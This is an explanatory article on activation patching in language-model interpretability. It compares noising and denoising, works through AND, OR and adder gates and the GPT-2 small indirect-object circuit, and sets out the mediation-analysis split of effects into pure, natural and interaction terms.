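# Noising and denoising in activation patching: how the direction of an intervention changes which parts of a circuit appear important

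## Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and circuits

Activation patching is a technique for finding out what the internal parts of a neural network do. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the intermediate values, called activations, then runs it on a similar input and overwrites the matching values with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part carried information relevant to the difference between the two inputs. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its components, and researchers use it mostly on language models. They can copy activations in either direction between the two runs, and the two directions often give the same component different scores, partly because of how a language model passes information along.

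### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones, then copies "value" vectors mostly from the positions that match best. The MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

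Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole arrangement as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds.

The plus signs matter for patching because a layer adds to the stream and never replaces it, so whatever earlier components put there stays available to every later one. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. If a researcher overwrites the output of one head in layer 9, one term of the sum changes. The other eleven heads in that layer read the same stream as before, the contributions of layers 0 to 8 stay the same, and the later layers read a stream that holds the new value alongside the old ones. The input therefore still reaches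 the output by many routes that avoid the patched head. These routes make up the bypass, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls their connections "bypass edges". They carry information from whichever prompt the model is currently running on, so a patched run is nearly always a mixture of two prompts.

The size of the bypass depends on the size of the patch. If a researcher overwrites the entire residual stream at every position after some layer, no bypass remains and the output becomes that of the other run. Overwriting the stream at a single position leaves a bypass through all the other positions.

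### A patching experiment, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The aim is to find the components that deal with the landmark and its location.

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in the fact of interest and in little else, such as "The Louvre is in", where the answer is "Paris". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.
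2. Choose which activations to patch, for example the output of one MLP layer. Other options are the residual stream at one layer and position, a single attention head, or a single neuron.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save (cache) those activations.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt. When the computation reaches the chosen MLP layer, overwrite its output with the saved one and let everything after it compute as usual.
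5. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of an unpatched run.
6. Repeat for every other component of the same type.

If the patch at some layer moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer's output carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

Here the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt, the one on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. "Corrupted" is a slightly misleading name, since the Louvre prompt is a normal sentence with a different correct answer. Copying can also go the other way. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one, and they copy clean activations into the corrupted run to see whether the model predicts "Paris" again.

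The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can find. An activation on "The Colosseum is in" reflects many facts, including that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation, an older technique that sets the activation to zero, removes all of this information, so a wrong answer could result from losing any of it. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the second prompt, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the text. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate what determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

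Activation patching cannot detect a component that produces the same output on both prompts. The patch replaces its value with an identical one, so the component scores zero even if the model's answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country.

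### The normalised score

To compare components, researchers need a number for how far the output moved. The usual starting point is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one; in the Colosseum example, the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Other metrics exist and can change the picture. Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference against the two unpatched runs:

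$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patched run behaves like the corrupted run, and a score of 1 means that it behaves like the clean run. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a patch that yields a logit difference of 1 scores (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The scale is the same for both patching directions. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run may raise the score from 0, and patching corrupted activations into the clean run may lower it from 1.

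Most scores fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside this range. For example, a patch scores above 1 if it makes the model favour the right answer more than it does on the clean prompt. The score becomes unstable when the model favours the right answer almost equally on both prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Where the technique came from, and its names

Several groups developed versions of this procedure for different purposes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed it from the statistics of medical trials, where a drug may act on a patient directly or through an intermediate effect. They treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediates and studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man"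 raised the probability of "he" to 31.5%. To measure a neuron's contribution to this shift, they ran the model on the nurse sentence but set the neuron to its value from the man sentence.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used interchange interventions, a method they credit to a 2020 paper by Geiger and others, to test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. They give the example of a network that adds three numbers. If some location in it holds the sum of the first two, then running the network on 1, 2, 3 with that location overwritten by its value from a run on 4, 5, 6 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for a prompt's subject (the Space Needle, say), then restored one clean internal state at a time to see which ones made the model name the right city again.

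The names for these interventions overlap. "Interchange intervention" is a general term for replacing activations in one run with those from another. "Resample ablation" usually means copying corrupted activations into a clean run. "Causal tracing" sometimes means copying clean activations into a run corrupted with random noise, and sometimes copying them into any corrupted run, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term.

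### Circuits

A sweep over a model's components yields a list of scores, which researchers usually want to use to find a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Even a small model has a large graph. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 (144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the output) and 32,491 edges, since every component can read what any earlier one added to the residual stream. Some researchers use a finer graph whose nodes are individual features, meaning directions in the model's internal space.

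The phrase "responsible for" in the definition is imprecise. A component might count as responsible because the behaviour fails without it, or because supplying it is enough to bring the behaviour back, and these two tests may identify different subgraphs.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Most of the evidence on patching methods comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), and one model, GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object, and "John", which appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of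 about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues reported 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out roughly this procedure. Heads in the table are labelled layer.head, with both indices starting at zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
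|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", store information about the token before it, the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use what the previous token heads stored at "and" to produce the same signal by another route |
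| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers stop working, then help to supply "Mary" |

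Several kinds of evidence support these roles. The name movers' average attention weight on the indirect object is 0.59. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the matrices that determine what these heads copy, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

They used patching with different prompt pairs to separate two kinds of information that the S-inhibition heads might pass on, the subject's name and its position. Patching in the heads' outputs from a sentence with random names in the same places, which keeps the position but loses the name, lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Patching from a sentence that swaps "Mary" and the first "John", which keeps the name but reverses the position, lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both the name and the position lowered it to −3.16, so the model favoured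 "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more.

Wang and colleagues point out gaps in the circuit. It contains only attention heads, yet the MLP layers also contribute something. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the behaviour. The eight backup heads are those that cleared a 2% threshold, which Wang and colleagues call arbitrary, and not all of them behave like name movers.

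### Why researchers still use it

Papers from 2026 still use GPT-2 small, which is far smaller and weaker than any model in commercial use, and the IOI circuit, a result from 2022, because together they provide a test case with a documented answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and runs six search algorithms on it to check that they recover the known heads as well as score highly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does its main experiments on four models about a hundred times larger, then uses GPT-2 small because other researchers had already established the heads' roles, so the components could not be chosen to suit the result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives two practical reasons for using the task, a one-token answer that is easy to score and templates that vary in controlled ways.

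*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for IOI circuits in two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have no equally established head-by-head reference.

The IOI circuit is well known, so when the method being tested is a language model agent, an agent that appears to discover the circuit may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including head numbers, apparently from memory, and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

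The reference list of heads came largely from experiments that patched in one direction. Wang and colleagues found most of their heads by patching activations from corrupted sentences, which had three unrelated names, into clean runs on normal IOI sentences along selected connections. A method that patches in the other direction and finds different heads is therefore not necessarily wrong.

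## Noising and denoising defined

Heimersheim and Nanda call the run that supplies an activation the source and the run that receives it the destination. Other authors call the destination the base or the target. Noising and denoising assign the clean and corrupted prompts to these roles in opposite ways.

| | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Source, which supplies the activation | Run on the corrupted prompt | Run on the clean prompt |
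| Destination, which receives it | Run on the clean prompt | Run on the corrupted prompt |
| What the bypass carries | Clean information | Corrupted information |
| What the researcher looks for | Patches that break the behaviour | Patches that restore the behaviour |

By these definitions, the Colosseum experiment was noising, and Zhang and Nanda's version with the Eiffel Tower was denoising.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* has a notation that keeps the two prompts apart. With slightly different letters, let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component under test. $Y(x)$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, on an ordinary run. $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the same metric when the model runs on $x$ but a researcher has overwritten $M$ with its value from $x'$. The two effects are then

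$$\text{noising effect} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$$

Both effects are positive for a component that helps the model give the right answer. Suppose again that the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. If noising an MLP layer lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the noising effect is 3, half of the gap of 6 between the two prompts. Denoising the same layer might raise the logit difference from −2 to −1, an effect of 1. The two effects can differ because $Y(x, M(x'))$ and $Y(x', M(x))$ come from different runs.

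Denoising puts a clean activation into a run where everything else comes from the corrupted prompt. This does not undo noising, because undoing it would mean putting the clean activation back into a run where everything else was already clean.

### Sufficient to restore, necessary to maintain

Heimersheim and Nanda read a positive denoising result as evidence that the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a positive noising result as evidence that they are necessary to maintain it. Other researchers have adopted this reading, for example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

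A component's clean value is necessary for the behaviour if corrupting it breaks the behaviour while the rest of the model still has clean inputs. The value is sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back while the rest of the model has corrupted inputs, since nothing else from the clean prompt was needed.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. If the model needs several components together, corrupting one of them does damage, but restoring it alone achieves nothing. When several components do the same job, restoring one is enough, and corrupting only that one does no harm.

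### Every single patch in an AND gate and an OR gate

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate both cases with a hypothetical circuit of three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. Only C connects to the output. In the tables below, 1 means that a component has its value from the clean prompt, and 0 means that it has its value from the corrupted prompt. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same coding. The behaviour appears when C is 1.

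In the first circuit, C = A AND B, so C is 1 only when both inputs are.

| Patched component | A, B, C under noising | Result | A, B, C under denoising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | Behaviour present | 0, 0, 0 | Behaviour absent |
| A | 0, 1, 0 | Breaks | 1, 0, 0 | No change |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | Breaks | 0, 1, 0 | No change |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | Breaks | 0, 0, 1 | Restored |

Noising finds all three components. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A leaves B corrupted and restoring B leaves A corrupted.

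In the second circuit, C = A OR B, so one clean input is enough.

| Patched component | A, B, C under noising | Result | A, B, C under denoising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | Behaviour present | 0, 0, 0 | Behaviour absent |
| A | 0, 1, 1 | No change | 1, 0, 1 | Restored |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | No change | 0, 1, 1 | Restored |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | Breaks | 0, 0, 1 | Restored |

In the OR circuit, denoising finds all three components and noising finds only C. In their paragraph on noising this circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda mistakenly write that only "denoising" C restores the output and that "denoising" found one component. It should read that only noising C breaks the behaviour and that noising found one component.

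In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) state the pattern as a general rule: noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. They add an ADDER gate, C = A + B, where C is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising A lowers C from 2 to 1, and denoising A raises it from 0 to 1, so both directions give A half of the total effect. The two directions agree because A's contribution does not depend on the value of B.

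Patching several components at once changes these results. Denoising A and B together restores the AND circuit, and noising them together breaks the OR circuit. The pair is therefore necessary in the OR circuit, even though neither component is necessary alone. If the OR circuit had ten redundant inputs, a researcher would have to noise all ten to break it but could restore it by denoising any one. Nanda gives the same warning about attention heads in *how to think about activation patching*. If many heads encode the same information and a little of it is enough, patching in any of them can produce a good logit difference even though no particular head is necessary.

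*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model, comparing patching a component with removing its contribution by editing the model's weights. Whether a patch flips the model's decision depends on how much the component differs between the two prompts, while the effect of removal depends on a quantity that involves only one of them. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. When several components each carry enough of the difference between the prompts, patching any one of them flips the decision, but removing any one may leave it unchanged.

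The tables also apply only when both A and B change between the prompts. If the corrupted prompt changes A but leaves B at 1, A gets the full score in both directions in the AND circuit and B gets zero, so the gate looks like a chain from A to C. In the OR circuit, C stays at 1 on both prompts, so patching has no effect to measure.

### Why denoising finds a cross-section

In both tables C scores fully under denoising, although C does nothing except combine what A and B provide. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with another invented circuit, in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The circuit has two working parts:

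- Attention head L0H0 (layer 0, head 0) copies the embedding of "Nobel", the vector that represents the token before the first layer, to the position of "Peace".
- Neuron L1N42 (neuron 42 in the MLP of layer 1) responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the logit of "Prize".

The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

| Node | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
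| Embedding of "Nobel" | Breaks the behaviour | No change, because "Peace" is missing |
| Embedding of "Peace" | Breaks the behaviour | No change, because "Nobel" is missing |
| Output of L0H0 | Breaks the behaviour | No change, because "Peace" is missing |
| Output of L1N42 | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |

The head's output and the "Peace" embedding form an AND gate whose result appears in the neuron, so the first three rows follow the earlier table. The last row depends on when the model computed the activation. The source run was clean, so the head had already copied "Nobel" across before the model computed L1N42, and the neuron's saved value includes the results of all the earlier steps. In the destination run, the embeddings and the head still hold information about random words, but this no longer matters because the patch has replaced the only value that depended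 on them.

The same holds for any late component, because its clean activation was computed from clean activations in the earlier layers. Restoring it makes it unnecessary to restore the earlier components that act through it. A high denoising score therefore shows that the relevant information has reached a node, but it is not evidence that the node computed that information. In the extreme case, restoring the residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores the answer, since the logits there depend on nothing else.

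Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit. A comment under the forum version of their guide defines a cross-section as a set of nodes whose removal would split the circuit in two. For example, if a circuit has two chains, P → Q → R and S → T → U, and the output needs both R and U, then restoring Q and T is enough to recover the output, even though P and S stay corrupted. Restoring R and U, or P and S, would also work. In the Nobel circuit, the neuron forms a cross-section by itself, the head's output and the "Peace" embedding form another, and the two embeddings form a third.

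Most exploratory sweeps restore one component at a time, so they can find only single-node cross-sections. In the two-chain circuit, such a sweep would find none of the six nodes. Noising one node at a time would find all six, because corrupting any node on either chain breaks the behaviour.

The contrast holds for circuits whose parallel branches are all necessary. If the output needed only one of R and U, restoring any node on either chain would be enough, so restoring Q alone would work even though Q is not a cross-section of the whole circuit. Noising would then need a cross-section, because the behaviour would persist until a patch corrupted both chains. A circuit with both kinds of branching gives a mix of these results, and neither direction alone is sure to find every node.

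### Swapping the clean and corrupted labels

In the Colosseum example, either prompt could serve as the clean one, since both have a correct answer. This makes it possible to derive an exact relation between noising and denoising.

We write a pair as (clean, corrupted). Noising the pair $(x, x')$ means running the model on $x$ with $M$ taken from $x'$. If we swap the labels, denoising the pair $(x', x)$ means running the model on the corrupted prompt, now $x$, with $M$ taken from the clean prompt, now $x'$. Noising $(x, x')$ and denoising $(x', x)$ are therefore the same run, with the same activations and logits.

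The scores match too if the metric changes sign when the labels change places. Let $Y$ be the logit of the answer to $x$ minus the logit of the answer to $x'$. After the swap, the right and wrong answers have exchanged roles, so the metric is $-Y$. The denoising effect for the swapped pair is

$$-Y(x, M(x')) - \big(-Y(x)\big) = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

which is the noising effect for the original pair. With the earlier numbers, noising lowered "Rome minus Paris" from 4 to 1, an effect of 3. If the Louvre prompt is the clean one, the metric is "Paris minus Rome", and the same patch raises it from −4 to −1, again an effect of 3. The total gap between the unpatched runs is 6 under both labellings, so the normalised effects also agree.

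If a dataset contains every pair in both orders equally often, a component's average noising effect equals its average denoising effect, because the noising runs over the whole dataset are the same as the denoising runs. On a single pair in a fixed order, noising and denoising are still different runs and can give very different scores.

The result requires interchangeable prompts, a metric that changes sign when the prompts are swapped, and a balanced dataset. The probability of the right answer does not change sign, so it does not meet the second condition. The IOI corruption with three unrelated names does not produce interchangeable prompts, because no name occurs twice in the corrupted sentence. That sentence therefore has no indirect object that could be the right answer after a swap, and researchers never use it as the clean prompt.

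Published scores for GPT-2 small are consistent with this. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranks the model's heads by average noising effect and by average denoising effect. The agreement between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect, is 0.919 on IOI pairs that swap the two names and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. The paper attributes the high value to the similarity of the swapped prompts, which keeps the interaction between a component and its bypass small. The derivation offers another explanation, which is that if swapped pairs occur about equally often in both orders, the averages should nearly coincide even if the two effects differ widely on individual pairs. Close agreement on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the direction of patching does not matter.

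Swapping the labels also changes the type of gate. Suppose that the model answers "Rome" only if components A and B both carry information about the Colosseum, and otherwise answers "Paris". With the Colosseum prompt as the clean one, this is an AND gate. With the Louvre prompt as the clean one, a single component that carries information about the Louvre is enough for the right answer, "Paris", so the same mechanism is an OR gate. In symbols, the swap replaces each value by 1 minus that value, and

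$$1 - (A \text{ AND } B) = (1 - A) \text{ OR } (1 - B)$$

Whether a mechanism counts as AND or OR depends partly on which prompt the researcher calls clean, even though the model itself stays the same. This also explains why the noising results for A and B in the AND table match their denoising results in the OR table, with "breaks" in place of "restored".

A balanced dataset can hide this structure. In the example, noising A has its full effect when the Colosseum prompt is clean and no effect when the Louvre prompt is clean, so its average effect is one half. The average denoising effect is also one half, and an ADDER gate would give the same averages. To distinguish the gates, a researcher has to keep the pairs in one order or look at the scores pair by pair. The exchange of AND and OR also assumes that a mixed input pushes the model all the way to the other answer. If the logit difference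 between "Rome" and "Paris" were instead halfway between its values in the two unpatched runs, the mechanism would look like an ADDER gate under either labelling.

### How far the words "necessary" and "sufficient" hold

In logic, a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome regardless of other conditions, and a necessary condition is present whenever the outcome occurs. A patching experiment tests much weaker claims, because it uses only particular prompts and one state of the rest of the model.

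In the Nobel circuit, patching results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two extra corruptions, one that replaces only "Nobel" with a random word and one that replaces only "Peace". If only "Nobel" changes, the "Peace" embedding is intact in the corrupted run, so denoising L0H0 now restores the behaviour. The head's output is now sufficient, although the head and the circuit are the same as before. If only "Peace" changes, the head copies "Nobel" correctly in both runs, so patching it has no effect in either direction. By these tests the head is then neither necessary nor sufficient, even though the model still relies on it to produce "Prize".

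The effect of a patch also depends on the state of the rest of the model. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, therefore calls an activation causally sufficient "in the target context", meaning in the run that received it. Denoising tests sufficiency with the rest of the model running on the corrupted prompt, and noising tests necessity with the rest running on the clean prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the two effects differ by an interaction term.

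Suppose that giving any component its clean value can only help the behaviour, as in the AND, OR and ADDER gates. A component that restores the behaviour when everything else is corrupted will then also do so when some of the other components are clean. Likewise, if corrupting a component breaks the behaviour when everything else is clean, the behaviour will also be absent when other components are corrupted. Under this assumption, a positive denoising result shows that the component is sufficient whichever of the other components are clean, and a positive noising result shows that it is necessary, at least for mixtures of the two prompts. Real models can violate the assumption. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, so a patch that succeeds while they are corrupted might fail when they are clean.

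*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is stricter about necessity. It notes that a patching result is usually an average over prompts, whereas necessity means that the output for a particular input would have been different without the component. An average noising effect of one half could mean that every prompt loses half of its logit difference, or that half of the prompts lose all of it and the others lose none. Claiming necessity also requires stating what stays fixed while the component changes. The paper also argues that a change in output after patching a set of components does not justify calling that set "the" mechanism, since other routes might have worked equally well. It still recommends testing both directions as a practical step, which seems right because passing both tests rules out more alternatives than passing only one.

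Both words also describe a yes-or-no outcome, while the logit difference is a scale. If ten components each contribute a tenth of the total effect and their contributions add up, noising and denoising both detect all ten with a threshold of 5% and none with a threshold of 20%. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that a good circuit may restore, say, 90% of performance, and suggest weighing the performance a circuit recovers against its size. A claim that some components are sufficient is therefore incomplete without the level of performance they restore.

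Researchers do not all use "sufficiency" and "necessity" for the same experiments. *LAWFUL* (2026), a framework for finding the components behind a model's physically consistent predictions, starts both of its tests from the unperturbed input. Its sufficiency test copies activations from the perturbed input into the circuit alone and checks whether this reproduces the model's full response to the perturbation. This is a noising run if the unperturbed input counts as the clean prompt. Its necessity test copies perturbed activations into everything except the circuit, which resembles denoising because only the circuit stays clean. This reverses the usual pairing of sufficiency with denoising and necessity with noising, because *LAWFUL* studies the response to the perturbation, which amounts to swapping the clean and corrupted labels. Comparing such claims across papers therefore requires checking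 which prompt the model was running on and which activations the researcher replaced.

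## Why the two directions give different scores

The AND and OR gates show that noising and denoising can disagree, but they are invented circuits with two inputs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains the disagreement for any component of a transformer. Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues posted the preprint in June 2026 and later revised it, and no direct reply seems to have appeared. The explanation comes from causal mediation analysis, the statistical method that Vig and colleagues brought to language models. The paper's central result is that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus a term for the interaction between a component and its bypass.

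### Four runs and three effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In an example that Vig and colleagues take from Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin, a researcher would want to observe a patient who took the drug but used only as much aspirin as they would have without it. Nobody can observe this, because each patient either took the drug or did not. In a neural network, researchers can observe the equivalent by doing a patched run.

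For patching, the treatment is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the mediator is the component $M$, and the direct route is the bypass. The component and the bypass can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs. The table keeps $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one (the preprint uses $a$ and $a'$). Its logit differences come from the earlier example of an MLP layer.

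| Run | Bypass | Component $M$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(x)$, unpatched | Clean | Clean | 4 |
| $Y(x, M(x'))$, noising | Clean | Corrupted | 1 |
| $Y(x', M(x))$, denoising | Corrupted | Clean | −1 |
| $Y(x')$, unpatched | Corrupted | Corrupted | −2 |

Let $\Phi(r, h)$ be the logit difference when the bypass contributes $r$ to the residual stream and the component contributes $h$, with $r'$ and $h'$ for the corrupted values. Denoising changes $h'$ to $h$ while the bypass stays corrupted. The preprint calls the result the pure indirect effect (PIE):

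$$\text{PIE} = \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r', h') = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$$

Noising compares the same two values of the component while the bypass stays clean. The preprint's name for this is the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{NIE} = \Phi(r, h) - \Phi(r, h') = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

The only difference between the two expressions is $r$ in place of $r'$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction (INT):

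$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x', M(x)) + Y(x')$$

so that NIE = PIE + INT. In the example, PIE is −1 + 2 = 1, NIE is 4 − 1 = 3, and INT is 4 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 2. The layer is worth 1 when the rest of the model has corrupted information and 3 when the rest has clean information.

The bypass has an effect of its own, which the preprint calls the pure direct effect (PDE). This is the change from making only the bypass clean, $Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x')$, or 3 in the example. The whole gap between the two prompts then splits into three parts:

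$$Y(x) - Y(x') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

which is 6 = 1 + 3 + 2. The last 2 appears only when both the component and the bypass are clean, so it belongs to neither of them alone. Noising includes it in the component's score and denoising leaves it out.

An interaction can be large enough to reverse an effect. The preprint cites a 1994 study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which drinking alcohol was associated with more infection in younger people and less in older people. An average over both age groups would have hidden this reversal.

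### The three gates again

The gates from the previous section now have exact values. Let A be the component and B its bypass.

| Mechanism | Both corrupted | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both clean | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND gate, neither input has any effect alone, so the whole effect is interaction. In the OR gate, A and B can each produce the full effect of 1 alone, so adding their effects counts it twice, and the INT of −1 corrects for this. In the additive case, the separate effects already sum to the total, so INT is 0.

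Components in trained models usually fall between these cases. The MLP layer in the example, with a PIE of 1 and an INT of 2, behaves partly like an adder and partly like an input to an AND gate.

### Two uses of the name "natural indirect effect"

Researchers use the name "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for both the noising and denoising effects. In Pearl's definition, as Vig and colleagues state it, the mediator takes the value it would have under the treatment while everything else stays at the baseline. With the clean prompt as the treatment, this is the denoising effect, $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$. The preprint *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls this effect PIE and uses NIE for the noising effect. Here NIE always means the noising effect.

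The experiments of Vig and colleagues are confusing in another way. They patched neurons from the man sentence into the nurse sentence, so the nurse sentence was the baseline, which fits Pearl's definition. But patching researchers would call the nurse sentence the clean prompt, because it is the one on which the model shows the gender bias being studied. Under that label, the runs are noising runs, and the effect matches the preprint's NIE except in sign and scale.

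### How far things move and how curved the network is

The size of INT depends on how much the component and the bypass differ between the two prompts, and on the shape of the computation that follows them. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass. Let $z'$ be the residual stream on the corrupted prompt just after the component has written to it. All later layers, together with the metric, form one function $\Psi$ from the residual stream to a number. Each of the four runs evaluates this function at a different point:

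$$Y(x') = \Psi(z') \qquad Y(x', M(x)) = \Psi(z' + \delta_M)$$

$$Y(x, M(x')) = \Psi(z' + \delta_B) \qquad Y(x) = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B)$$

If $\Psi$ were a straight-line function, adding $\delta_M$ would change the output by the same amount from any starting point, and INT would be zero. INT therefore measures how much the effect of adding $\delta_M$ changes once $\delta_B$ is also present. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* expands each of the four terms as a Taylor series around $z'$. The constant and first-order terms cancel, which leaves

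$$\text{INT} \approx \delta_M^\top H \, \delta_B$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ at $z'$, a measure of how curved the function is there. In a transformer, the curvature comes from the softmax inside attention, the activation functions of the MLP layers, and layer normalisation.

The gates provide a simple check of the formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, A AND B equals $AB$, whose mixed second derivative is 1, and A OR B equals $A + B - AB$, whose mixed second derivative is −1. The mixed second derivative of $A + B$ is 0. When both changes equal 1, the formula gives exactly the values of INT in the table.

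Under this approximation, INT is zero if the component or the bypass does not change between the prompts, or if the later computation has no curvature around $z'$. It is also zero if the two changes are in directions that the curvature does not couple, or if their contributions cancel.

The formula also predicts that the two directions will agree more closely when the prompts are similar. If both changes are halved, the denoising effect falls to about half, since to a first approximation it is proportional to $\delta_M$. INT falls to a quarter because it depends on the product of the two changes, so the disagreement shrinks faster than the effects.

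The preprint tests the approximation by gradually moving the activations of six IOI heads from their clean values towards their corrupted ones. INT changed in proportion to the distance moved, as expected when $\delta_M$ changes and $\delta_B$ stays fixed. The slope was negative for the name mover head 9.9 and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6.

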